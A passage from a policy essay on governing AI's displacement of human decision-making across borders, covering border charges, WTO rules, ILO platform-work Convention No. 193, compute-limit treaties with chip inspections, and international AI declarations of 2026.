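Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* describes a similar difficulty for governments that want to tax AI at home. A border charge is harder still because foreign systems can be difficult to notice. *Artificial Intelligence and Trade*, a book chapter on trade law, gives the hypothetical example of a city where little-known companies in China, the US and Singapore run the traffic signals and dispatch the garbage trucks.

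A country could borrow CBAM's use of default values and treat every foreign decision as fully automated unless the supplier proved otherwise. This would put the burden of proof on the company that has the records, but it would also overcharge honest suppliers who kept poor records.

Digital products delivered electronically don't pass through customs, and some trade agreements, including the one between the US, Mexico and Canada, forbid customs duties on them. The government would probably have to collect the charge from the domestic buyer, as many countries already do with value added tax on imported services.

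### Conditions that need no measure of AI

A market-access condition needs a yes-or-no answer to whether a person made the decision, so regulators don't have to estimate how much AI contributed. Governments could use several kinds:

| Condition | How it would work for insurance claims | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Licensing** | Only a licensed claims handler may refuse a claim, wherever that person works | The handler can sign without reading |
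| **Audit rights** | Inspectors may visit the supplier and plant faulty files among the real ones | Inspections abroad are expensive and may need another government's consent |
| **Liability of the local seller** | The insurer pays a penalty for any refusal that no person reviewed | Somebody has to discover the missing review |
| **Certification** | An approved body checks the supplier's staff and procedures | The supplier usually pays the body that checks it |
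| **Public procurement** | A state insurer buys only from suppliers with human reviewers | Private insurers can still buy from anyone |

Liability looks especially useful because the government doesn't have to act against a supplier in another country. It can penalise the insurer, which then has a reason to watch the supplier. The penalty must outweigh what the insurer saves by skipping review. An insurer saves €5 by buying an unreviewed decision for €5 instead of a reviewed one for €10. If investigators catch one unreviewed decision in 50, the penalty must exceed €250 per decision caught.

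Audit rights have a precedent in EU financial law, which since January 2025 has required banks and insurers to secure rights of inspection and audit in their contracts with technology suppliers that support critical functions. A rule on human review could use the same clauses. The idea of supervising AI across borders is now common enough that *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of countries' AI governance, checks whether market-access arrangements or compliance reviews cover foreign AI services.

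A market-access condition doesn't necessarily protect domestic jobs. If the foreign firm can add human review for €3 because its wages are lower, it will charge €8 and still win the contract. A border charge that gave full credit for human review would have the same result. A person would decide the claim in both cases, which may be all the voters wanted, but the domestic reviewers would lose their work.

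### Bans on goods made with forced labour

Import bans on goods made with forced labour are the nearest precedent, because they also depend on how a product was made rather than on what it is. The US has had such a ban since 1930 but rarely used it before 2016, partly because an exception let goods in when American production couldn't meet demand.

The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, avoids most of the measurement problem. Customs officers presume that anything made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region involved forced labour, unless the importer provides clear and convincing evidence that it didn't. In about three years, officers stopped more than 16,000 shipments, worth almost $3.7 billion.

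Companies responded, though often only for their American customers. In 2023, researchers at Sheffield Hallam University reported that several solar manufacturers had set up a supply chain without Xinjiang materials for the US and kept another for everyone else. Xinjiang's share of the world's solar-grade polysilicon fell from about 45% in 2020 to 35% in 2022, but factories elsewhere in China were expanding quickly, so the ban may explain little of that fall.

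Some banned material still gets in. In 2024 two testing firms found traces of Xinjiang cotton in 19% of the samples they took from American and other retailers. Much of China's cotton reaches Western shops through garment factories in other countries, so its origin is hard to trace on paper. The testers could identify the cotton from its chemistry, but an automated decision has no comparable marker of its origin.

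A supplier of claims decisions could split its business as the solar manufacturers did, using human reviewers for the strict country and software for the others. The rule would then achieve a local aim but not a worldwide one.

The EU has passed its own ban on products made with forced labour, which is due to apply from December 2027. It has no presumption like the American one, so the authorities have to prove forced labour. If the EU ban blocks far fewer goods than the American one, that would suggest an AI rule also needs to put the burden of proof on the supplier.

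### What trade law allows

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise not to favour one member's goods over another's, or domestic goods over similar imports. Claims handling is a service, and a country must treat foreign service suppliers no worse than its own only in the sectors it has agreed to open. A condition is probably easier to defend than a charge, because a requirement of human review can apply in the same words to domestic and foreign suppliers, whereas only imports would face the €6 charge.

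A measure that breaks these promises can still be lawful if it falls under an exception. The exceptions include measures necessary to protect public morals or human health and, for goods, some measures to conserve natural resources. The government must also apply the measure without arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination, and must not use it as a disguised restriction on trade. Governments have often lost on these last conditions.

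In the Shrimp–Turtle case, four Asian countries challenged an American ban on shrimp from countries that didn't require nets with escape hatches for sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that protecting turtles could justify a ban based on how people caught the shrimp. But it ruled against the US for demanding essentially its own programme from everyone and for giving Caribbean countries more time and help than Asian ones. The US then agreed to accept comparably effective programmes and offered to negotiate with the Asian countries. Malaysia challenged the ban again and lost in 2001.

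US–Gambling is closer to AI because it concerned a service that people bought online. Antigua and Barbuda complained that American law kept its betting sites out of a market the US had agreed to open. In 2005 the Appellate Body accepted that the US could restrict online gambling to protect public morals and public order. The US still lost on one point, because it couldn't show that its ban on remote betting applied equally to American companies that took bets on horse races. When the US failed to change its law, a WTO arbitrator allowed Antigua to retaliate by no more than $21 million a year.

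These rulings suggest that a country could require human decisions in imported services if it required them just as strictly at home. It would have trouble defending the rule if it let domestic insurers automate small claims but forbade foreign ones to do so. It would also have to show that its people see this as a moral issue, and a long-standing domestic law would help. In 2014 the Appellate Body accepted Europeans' moral objections to seal hunting as grounds for restricting seal products, although it found the EU's exceptions unfair.

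Saving jobs is not among the exceptions to WTO rules. *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO*, an essay in the *Yale Journal of International Law*, argues that the existing rules are poorly suited to a general-purpose technology, partly because governments have to use them product by product. It proposes that the WTO let countries treat AI that replaces workers differently from AI that assists them. An inspector would have to tell the two apart, but the same software can do either, depending on how an employer uses it.

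Trade law also constrains governments less than it used to. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the US blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses a case can therefore often appeal and leave the dispute unresolved. *The World Trade Organization After Trump* (Howse, 2026) examines the further strain that President Trump's second-term tariffs have put on the system. Russia brought a WTO complaint against CBAM in May 2025, but even a clear ruling might not settle the dispute.

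### Retaliation and disguised protection

Countries that dislike a border measure can retaliate without waiting for a ruling. In 2012 the EU began requiring airlines to hold carbon allowances for flights into and out of Europe. China told its airlines not to take part and held up orders for Airbus aircraft, and the US Congress moved to stop American airlines from complying. The EU suspended the requirement for intercontinental flights before any airline had to hand in allowances for them.

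A charge on AI services would fall on industries that matter even more to the US government, which has already threatened tariffs over Europe's digital rules. A small country that depends on American cloud computing might have to drop the charge within weeks.

Foreign governments can also respond by collecting the money themselves. CBAM credits carbon prices that producers pay at home, so a government that introduces one keeps revenue that would otherwise go to Europe. Patnaik, Wiley and Schrag (2026), in *A voluntary export fee (VEF) on pollution*, propose that the US let its exporters choose to pay such a fee and that the government spend the proceeds on cleaner American manufacturing. A similar credit for AI could defeat its purpose. A foreign government could tax automated decisions at €6 each, and its firms would owe nothing more at the border. The tax would protect the domestic firm's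 sales without putting people in charge of the foreign firms' decisions.

Critics say border measures protect domestic companies while claiming to serve a better cause. They are partly right, since the domestic claims firm would want the charge even if it cared nothing about human judgment. Poorer exporters make the same complaint about carbon border charges, and Böhringer and colleagues' finding that border adjustment shifts costs to other countries helps explain why.

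How far the complaint is justified would depend on the details of the charge. A foreign firm with real reviewers should pay nothing. If better tools cut the cost of human review at home from €6 to €2, the charge should also fall to €2. Domestic firms would know about the saving before the government did, and would have good reason not to report it.

### Border measures that people have proposed for AI

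Nobody seems to have proposed a border charge that matches the cost of having people make decisions instead of AI. Governments have used border measures against AI for other reasons. In January 2026 the US put a 25% tariff on imports of some advanced AI chips meant for customers outside the country, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The Trump administration has also tried to stop imports of Chinese AI, according to WITA (2026), a trade association in Washington. Neither measure requires anyone in the US to use less AI.

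*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) makes the closest proposal, though its aim is safety. An international organisation would certify countries whose oversight of AI meets a common standard. Certified countries could ban goods from uncertified ones if AI was used anywhere in their supply chain. Because the organisation would certify whole countries, nobody would have to measure how much AI went into a particular product.

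That creates a larger problem than the one it solves. Because so many companies now use AI somewhere in their business, a strict reading would ban almost everything an uncertified country makes. Few governments would impose such a ban on a major trading partner, and the threat would be credible only if many countries joined in.

Carbon research also suggests that wider participation reduces leakage. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, a border adjustment lowers the estimated leakage rate by about 8 percentage points. Expanding the scheme to countries that produce another 17% of world emissions lowers it by about as much.

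## International labour standards as a floor under competition

Border measures let one country defend its own rules. Governments can also agree on a minimum for everyone, so that no country gains by going lower. They have tried to do this for working conditions since 1919, when the peace treaty with Germany created the International Labour Organization (ILO), now a United Nations agency with 187 member states.

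Competition between countries was one of the founders' main reasons for creating the International Labour Organization (ILO). The preamble to its constitution calls any nation's failure to adopt humane working conditions "an obstacle in the way of other nations" that want to improve theirs. A mill owner in Lille could accept a shorter working day more easily if his competitors in Manchester had to accept it too.

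The ILO's first convention, also from 1919, limited industrial work to eight hours a day and 48 a week. Austria, Italy, Latvia and France ratified it on condition that other industrial countries did the same, but Britain and Germany never ratified it. The four acted like players in an assurance game, who hold back only if they expect the others to. France had already introduced the eight-hour day in its own law, however, so only its international commitment depended on what other countries did.

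### How the ILO makes and supervises rules

Each member state has four votes at the ILO's annual conference. The government casts two, and delegates for the country's employers and workers cast one each. They can vote differently, as in June 2026, when India's government abstained in the vote on platform work while its employer and worker delegates voted in favour, according to SuperKalam's *India’s refusal to uphold a global gig work law* (2026).

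A convention needs two thirds of the votes to be adopted, but it binds only the states that later ratify it. Every government, even one that voted no, must put a new convention before its parliament or another competent authority, normally within a year, though it doesn't have to recommend ratification.

States that ratify an ILO convention must report regularly on what they have done to apply it. Independent experts examine the reports and publish their criticisms, and a conference committee then questions some of the governments in public. The committee examined 23 countries' cases in 2026, according to the ILO's *International Labour Conference ends with adoption of the first Convention* (2026). Unions and employers' organisations can also accuse a government of breaking a convention it has ratified. A complaint from a conference delegate or another state that has ratified the convention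 can lead to a commission of inquiry, but the ILO cannot impose fines.

If a government ignores a commission of inquiry, Article 33 of the ILO's constitution lets the ILO's conference take whatever action it considers wise. The conference first used this power in 2000, when it asked members to make sure their dealings with Myanmar did not support forced labour there. In 2003 the US banned imports from Myanmar through a law that cited the ILO's decision, though the main reason for the ban was the military government's attacks on the opposition. The ILO lifted its last measures in 2013, after political reforms. It used Article 33 against Belarus in 2023 and against Myanmar again in 2025.

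### Do countries undercut one another?

Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati tested the founders' argument in 2013, using data on labour rights in 135 countries from 1985 to 2002. In simplified form, they estimated:

standards in one country = ρ × (average standards in competing countries) + effects of income, politics and other conditions

Davies and Vadlamannati found that a country tends to weaken its labour protections when its competitors weaken theirs.

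An invented example shows how this can spread. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and a new government in country A cuts labour protection by 10 points. Country B responds with a cut of 5, A then cuts another 2.5, and so on. In total, A loses 13.3 points and B loses 6.7. If a binding standard stops B from cutting at all, A loses only 10. The standard therefore helps workers in A even if A never accepted it. An improvement in one country can likewise encourage improvements elsewhere.

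The effect was stronger for enforcement than for the laws themselves, and strongest among countries whose standards were already weak. A government has to repeal a safety law in public, but it may be able to send out fewer inspectors without attracting attention. Enforcement of a rule requiring human review of AI decisions could weaken in the same way.

Rich countries may also compete by weakening labour protections. William Olney studied 26 OECD countries between 1985 and 2007 and found that they weakened employment protection in response to similar changes in other countries, and that weaker protection attracted more investment by American multinationals.

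Trade can also push standards up. In a 2009 study of 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002, Brian Greenhill, Layna Mosley and Aseem Prakash reported that a country's total trade mattered less than where its exports went. Countries that exported to places with strong laws on unions and collective bargaining tended to adopt stronger laws themselves, much as carmakers adopted California's exhaust standards. The effect on workplace practices was weaker.

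These two findings are compatible, because an exporter's government can satisfy foreign customers by passing a good law and compete with its neighbours by not enforcing it. However, both studies end in 2002 and rely on counts of reported violations, which may rise simply because journalists and unions become freer to report them.

### Whether ratification changes practice

The evidence that ILO conventions improve working conditions is weak. Robert Flanagan, an economist at Stanford, found that ratification made no clear difference to working conditions once he allowed for countries' incomes and other influences. Dursun Peksen and Robert Blanton (2017) found that countries that had ratified more of the core conventions tended to treat workers worse. They suspect that some governments ratify as an easy way to deflect criticism.

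David Strang and Patricia Chang found that ratifying the ILO's social security conventions was associated with higher welfare spending in industrial countries between 1960 and 1980. These countries had the tax offices and civil servants to carry out what they had promised.

All of these comparisons are hard to interpret because a government's reasons for ratifying can distort the results. It may ratify because it was about to improve conditions anyway, which makes the convention look effective, or because it is being criticised for bad conditions, which makes the convention look harmful. Conventions can also change practice in countries that haven't ratified them, since judges and unions cite them. Ratification seems rarely to achieve much in a country where nobody has the power or the money to enforce it.

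### Better Factories Cambodia

Inspection worked better in Cambodia, where the US rewarded compliance. In the 1990s the US limited clothing imports through quotas. Under a 1999 agreement, it promised to raise Cambodia's quotas by up to 14% a year if the country's garment factories substantially complied with Cambodian labour law and international standards. ILO inspectors began visiting the factories in 2001 and named those that failed to correct problems.

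The reward went to the country as a whole, so a factory could have broken the law and still shared in the extra exports. Cambodia's government dealt with this by giving export quotas only to factories that joined the inspection scheme. Compliance improved, and by the end of 2004 the industry employed more than 250,000 people.

The quotas ended worldwide at the start of 2005, and the American reward ended with them. Cambodia's clothing exports kept growing, and the inspections continued as Better Factories Cambodia. Western brands valued the inspection reports, but Cambodia was also lucky that the US and the EU restricted Chinese clothing imports again until 2008.

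Publicity seems to have helped. The programme stopped naming individual factories in 2006. Debra Ang and three other economists found that compliance then improved more slowly but mostly didn't decline, and that factories supplying brands with a reputation to protect complied better. The programme began naming factories again in 2014.

The inspections did less for wages and unions. Real pay in the industry fell between 2001 and 2011, and in January 2014 security forces killed at least four people during protests over the minimum wage. Inspectors could get a locked fire exit opened at little cost to the owner, but higher wages would have raised the low prices that had attracted buyers.

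An AI agreement could copy the design by offering easier market access to countries whose firms kept people in charge of certain decisions. It would need a reward large enough to matter and inspectors who could tell whether a person had actually made a decision or only signed it.

### The convention on platform work

On June 12, 2026, the International Labour Conference adopted the ILO's first binding rules on automated decisions, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. The Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention (No. 193) covers platform workers, who get jobs through apps and websites where software often sets the pay, assigns tasks and closes accounts.

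Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that China, Japan, France and South Africa voted in favour and Britain abstained. The US representative, Lorenzo Riboni, argued that rigid rules would hinder innovation and harm the workers they were meant to help. The US and New Zealand were the only governments to vote no, according to RIPESS (2026), a network that promotes the solidarity economy. Each government has two votes, so together they cast at most four of the eight votes against.

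A year earlier, delegates had fought over whether the rules should be binding. A Brazilian official quoted in Brasil de Fato's *Dignifying Labor* (2025) said that employers in the US, China and Japan had wanted only a recommendation, which no country has to follow. The conference had meant to adopt a recommendation alongside the convention to explain how to apply it, but Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that the delegates ran out of time.

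The articles on automated systems, in ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), oblige governments to make platforms do the following:

| Article | Duty | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| **13** | Tell workers before they start, and tell their representatives, that automated systems monitor or evaluate work or generate decisions, and how far this affects conditions or access to work | How much detail to give |
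| **14** | Use automated systems responsibly, consistent with fundamental rights at work | What counts as responsible |
| **15(1)(a)** | Explain in writing, on request, significant automated decisions that harm a worker's working arrangements and access to work | How specific the explanation must be |
| **15(1)(b)** | Review, on request and "as appropriate", automated decisions that withhold pay, suspend or close an account, or end the work | When a review is appropriate |
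| **15(2)** | Have "appropriate human involvement" in the explanations and reviews | Whether a person must be able to reverse the decision |

The last gap matters most. In *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, De Stefano (2026) thinks a person must be able to hear the worker's side, examine the facts and reverse the outcome. He argues that having software rerun the same data through the same rules would not be a real review. His reading of "review" is sensible, but he advised the workers' side during the negotiations, and a platform's lawyers might say that having a person monitor the appeals software is enough human involvement.

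The drafting history won't easily settle the question. De Stefano explains that the employers' and workers' spokespersons negotiated Articles 14 and 15 in private, so there is little record of what they meant. MacDonald, Wijekoon and Congiu report in *ILO Adopts a Convention Governing Platform Workers* that the rules on automated management were heavily contested, partly because some delegates thought the ILO should not be regulating technology.

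A platform might also avoid Article 15 by having a clerk approve every account closure, then arguing that the clerk made the decision. The EU's data protection law has a similar weakness. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* points out that the law's protection covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so a little human involvement may take a decision outside it.

### When the convention takes effect

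Convention No. 193 comes into force 12 months after two countries have ratified it, and then only for those two. For each later country, it takes effect 12 months after that country ratifies. A ratifying country can't withdraw until the convention has been in force for ten years.

No country appears to have ratified the convention yet. Mauritius has come closest. According to *Mauritius*, a notice from the international union federation BWI, the country's labour minister told union leaders on September 7 that it would ratify soon. Brazil's labour minister, Luiz Marinho, told NeoFeed that he was preparing a bill on platform work in response to the convention. The bill would change Brazilian law but not necessarily ratify the convention. Argentina's Chamber of Deputies has received a bill to approve the convention, although the government abstained in the vote on the convention.

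An earlier ILO convention suggests how soon the platform rules might take effect. The ILO adopted its convention on violence and harassment at work in June 2019, and Uruguay became the first country to ratify it a year later, as Modern Diplomacy's *Uruguay first to ratify ILO Violence and Harassment Convention* (2020) reports. The convention came into force in June 2021. At the same speed, the platform rules would bind the first countries in June 2028, more than five years after the ILO put the subject on its agenda.

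MacDonald and colleagues, who write for an American employers' law firm, expect dozens of countries, but not the US, to ratify eventually. The US has ratified only two of the ILO's ten fundamental conventions, so its absence would not be unusual.

### What the convention offers as a model for AI

Article 15 lets software keep making decisions and gives workers a way to challenge some of them afterwards. This limits delegation much less than the Illinois therapy act, which requires human approval in advance.

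A right to have a person review account closures is also much cheaper than a rule that a person must make every decision, which should help it survive competition. Suppose a ride-hailing platform has 100,000 drivers and closes 1,000 accounts a month. If half of those drivers ask for a review and each review takes an hour of staff time at €30, the platform pays €15,000 a month, or 15 cents a driver. Now suppose the law required a person to assign every ride. If each driver makes 300 trips a month and each assignment takes a minute at the same hourly rate, the platform pays €15 million a month, or €150 a driver. A rival in another country would gain a serious advantage from avoiding the assignment rule but almost nothing from avoiding the review rule.

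The convention's reach is narrow. Le Poidevin cites a World Bank estimate of 154 million to 435 million platform workers, at most about one in eight workers worldwide. Yet ordinary employers also manage people by algorithm. In an OECD survey of 6,047 managers that Wolters Kluwer describes, 90% of American managers and 79% of European ones worked at firms with at least one algorithmic management tool. Wolters Kluwer's article proposes the convention as a benchmark for these workplaces too, and notes that the ILO's 2011 convention on domestic workers anticipated protections that later covered everyone.

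The convention doesn't stop a platform from replacing its workers. Article 17 forbids closing an account on discriminatory or unlawful grounds. De Stefano thinks this could cover arbitrary closures, but a company that closes its drivers' accounts because driverless cars have become cheaper has an ordinary commercial reason. After the replacement, no drivers remain to ask for an explanation. The Chinese courts that made employers compensate workers replaced by AI went further, but they didn't stop the replacement either.

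Better minimum standards for human workers could even slightly speed up their replacement. If minimum pay and insurance add €1 to the cost of a ride with a human driver, a driverless car can cost €1 more per ride to run and still compete. Drivers should still be insured, but a country that wants people to keep this work would need a separate rule about who or what may do it.

China, one of the two largest AI powers, endorsed an international right to challenge automated decisions when it voted for the convention. But Hong Kong Labour Rights Monitor's *China Backs Landmark ILO Gig Work Convention* contrasts the vote with the treatment of Chen Guojiang, a Beijing delivery rider who founded an informal riders' alliance. Police held him for 26 days in 2019 after he urged riders to stop taking orders, and arrested him again in 2021. The convention also protects the right to organise, so China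 could ratify it and still fit the pattern that Peksen and Blanton found.

American opposition will matter less for work that has to be done locally, such as delivering meals in Paris, than for work that can be done anywhere, such as labelling images online for an AI company. Under Article 19, the law of the country where the work is done should "preferably" apply, which makes it harder for a platform to choose a convenient law in its contracts. But the platform can still send the tasks to people in countries that haven't ratified the convention.

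A convention that reserved some jobs or decisions for people across the whole economy would cost American companies far more than one requiring written explanations and a few hours of review. The US government voted against the cheaper convention, and it would have a strong commercial reason to stay out of the more expensive one while other countries' firms paid for human staff.

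## Agreements between states to restrain AI

A country can keep human judges on its own, but it can't stop a foreign laboratory from building an AI system that threatens everyone. Some researchers therefore want the US, China and eventually every other state to limit AI development together.

### Why one country's pause might not last

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if Congress ordered American companies to stop training more powerful AI models, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody else did, developers elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and think superintelligence could cause human extinction. They want development to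 stop until researchers know how to control it, which might take decades.

Their colleague Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, applies the argument to slowing or steering AI development as well as halting it. Even a government that trusts its own regulation faces economic and military pressure to keep up with its rivals, so it will hold back for long only if it can check that they are too. In an assurance game, such checks can be enough to sustain restraint.

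This argument is convincing for rules on AI that would be dangerous wherever people built it, but not for rules with a local aim, such as the Illinois therapy act.

### Limits on training

Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, which takes far more computing than running the finished model. Scher and colleagues would limit the number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

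| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | Allowed freely |

The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two freely downloadable models from 2025, took about four and five times as much computing.

Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored data centre. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 of them would reach the two limits in:

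10²² ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) = 625,000 seconds, or about a week

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) = 62.5 million seconds, or about two years

A cheat with one small cluster could therefore pass the lower limit quickly but would take years to pass the upper one.

Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Inspectors would keep access to the monitored data centres at least until chips could reliably report their own activity. Governments would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, and would interview researchers to check that they were obeying. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

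### Why chips make an agreement possible

A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, and a small number of factories make nearly all the advanced ones. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Most of the world's AI computing capacity is also in relatively few large data centres. Inspectors could therefore monitor much of the industry by watching a limited number of sites. Barnett points out that the US and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust.

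He also lists developments that could close this option, and judges how easily governments could reverse them:

| Development | Why it would weaken an agreement | Could governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips spread to many small or hidden sites | Inspectors can't find them all | With difficulty |
| More countries make advanced chips | Inspectors have more factories to watch | With difficulty |
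| Developers train one model across many small sites | Each site stays within the chip limit | With difficulty |
| Better methods reduce the computing needed | Dangerous models fit under the training limit | Almost impossible |
| Somebody trains a dangerous model | Nobody can prove that every copy is gone | Almost impossible |
| Society comes to depend on AI | Voters and firms resist restraint | With difficulty |

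Better methods could quickly make a limit on computing ineffective. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that needs ten times the permitted computing today would fit under the limit in about two years at the slower rate and about seven months at the faster one. The restrictions on research are meant to stop these improvements.

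### What the agreement would leave alone

Under both papers' proposals, people could keep running existing models. An insurer could still have software refuse claims, and a ministry could still have it decide who receives benefits. Such an agreement would therefore not affect most everyday delegation of decisions to AI, and any country that wanted people to make those decisions would still need its own rules.

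An agreement to stop improving AI could make it easier for countries to maintain rules that keep people in charge, because their competitors' software would no longer get better every year. These countries could still fall further behind for some time, since most firms have barely begun to use the models they already have.

Barnett allows people to run existing models because he assumes that none is catastrophically dangerous. He counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help to develop a catastrophically dangerous one. AI already does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, so governments might soon have to monitor the use of models too. But inspectors would be looking for weapons design or AI research, and would have no reason to stop a ministry from using software to administer benefits.

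### Barrett's theory of self-enforcing agreements

There is no world government to force a state to stay in a treaty. The economist Scott Barrett therefore asked in 1994 which environmental agreements would be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

In a simplified version of his theory, N identical countries each decide whether to restrain themselves. Restraint costs a country c, and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of b. One country alone has no reason to act if b is less than c. A group of k countries gains from acting together if:

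kb > c

The self-enforcing group is the smallest one whose members gain from restraint. If a member left, the others would no longer gain from restraint and would give it up, so the country that left would lose too. In any larger group, a country can leave and still benefit from the other members' restraint.

Suppose there are ten countries and c is 100:

| | b = 12 | b = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **Countries in the self-enforcing group** | 9 | 3 |
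| **Total gain if all ten took part** | 200 | 3,000 |
| **Total gain from the self-enforcing group** | 180 | 900 |

Nearly all of the ten countries take part when cooperation is worth little, but seven can stay out when it is worth a great deal, because three are enough to make restraint worthwhile for themselves. Each of the three then gains 20, while each outsider gains 120.

The theory is less discouraging for frontier AI because countries are far from identical. An agreement between just the US and China could cover most frontier AI development. Also, if a single reckless developer could cause a disaster for everyone, a country that left the agreement couldn't rely on the others' restraint to keep it safe. But a state that left might gain military power over the members, which is a bigger temptation than avoiding the cost of cleaner power stations.

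Barrett concluded that a successful treaty has to change what countries gain by staying out.

### How the Montreal Protocol drew countries in

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted trade in CFCs, chemicals in refrigerators and aerosols that were destroying the ozone layer. Members agreed to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop importing refrigerators and other products that contained them. A country could avoid these restrictions by joining or by showing that it already met the treaty's limits.

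Trade restrictions put more pressure on countries outside an agreement as its membership grows. Suppose joining costs a country 20, and staying out costs it 2 for every member that restricts trade with it. The country is better off joining only once there are more than ten members. The Montreal Protocol therefore took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption of the ozone-depleting substances it controlled, had ratified it. South Korea, a large exporter of manufactured goods, joined in 1992, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

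Trade restrictions were only one reason for this success. Rich members also paid poorer ones to switch to other chemicals, and chemical companies expected to profit from selling the substitutes. The US expected to gain more than it paid even if it acted alone. Few governments believe the same about pausing AI.

The Montreal Protocol required members to consider banning goods that were made with CFCs but didn't contain them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs in a factory. In 1993 the members decided that this wasn't feasible. AI chips are like CFCs, because they are physical products from a few factories. An automated decision is more like the cleaned electronics, because nothing in it shows how it was made. The Montreal approach therefore suits limits on training AI much better than limits on delegating decisions to it.

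### The minimum tax and the American exemption

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each country. The agreement includes a top-up rule that reduces the gain from undercutting it. If a French company earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%, France can collect the missing €10 million, or less after a deduction for wages and buildings. If France doesn't, other countries where the company operates can.

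The low-rate country then attracts little extra business by keeping its rate low, so it has reason to collect the €10 million itself. Ireland and Bermuda both introduced a 15% minimum tax for large multinationals. The top-up rule removes much of the reward for undercutting other countries' rates in Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model.

But the US still obtained an exemption. President Trump rejected the agreement in January 2025, and Republicans in Congress drafted a tax on investors from countries that applied the rule to American companies. That June the other members of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, accepted an exemption in principle, and Congress dropped the threatened tax. In January 2026 the wider group of countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from most top-up taxes, on the grounds that the US has its own minimum tax on foreign profits. These companies still pay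 top-up taxes that a country charges on profits earned within its borders.

An AI agreement with a similar rule could probably withstand defection by a small country, but not determined opposition from the United States. A top-up rule would also be harder to design for human review than for tax. France can collect a tax that Bermuda didn't charge, but it can't add human review to a case that a company in Bermuda has already decided with software.

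### What the declarations of 2026 require

International commitments on AI up to mid-2025 were mostly soft law, meaning promises without legal force, according to Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The ILO's convention on platform work will bind the states that ratify it, but it doesn't limit AI development. Nor does any international commitment made since September 2026:

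| Initiative | Who has agreed | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei's call to slow down, September | No government | Nothing |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September | Not yet law | Nothing unless Congress passes it |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September | Both governments | Talks and a means of reporting incidents, with no duty to slow down |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 29 | Six companies | Voluntary safety controls and audits |
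| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November 9 | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts, with no deadlines |
| US–China pledge on military AI, November | Presidents Trump and Xi | Human involvement in military decisions, with no published method of checking |
| António Guterres's call for a global framework, November 23 | No government | Nothing |

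Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and to pause advanced AI development. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that Casar now gives priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. As an American law, the bill wouldn't stop a Chinese company from doing the same work in China.

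The White House Accord covers internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards, but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Reuters reported on December 3 that the companies had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year. The companies can abandon the accord, so it isn't a democratic brake.

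France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, but the US, China, Google and Meta did not (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). Without the US and China, the signatories couldn't limit most frontier development even if they turned their promises into law. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants countries to agree within a year on a framework with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

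US–China talks matter more because the two countries could do so much on their own. Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to raise through the new channel or what each side would have to report, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The dialogue still included no commitment to slow development when Bessent described it in November, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

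The military pledge comes closer to limiting delegation to AI. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent extending the idea to "any military decisions" that AI makes. But he also spoke of "major military actions", which could let software choose individual targets once a person had approved the operation. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that, more than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the pledge would work. Even when a person must approve a strike, an officer could do so carelessly.

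### Export controls as a substitute for consent

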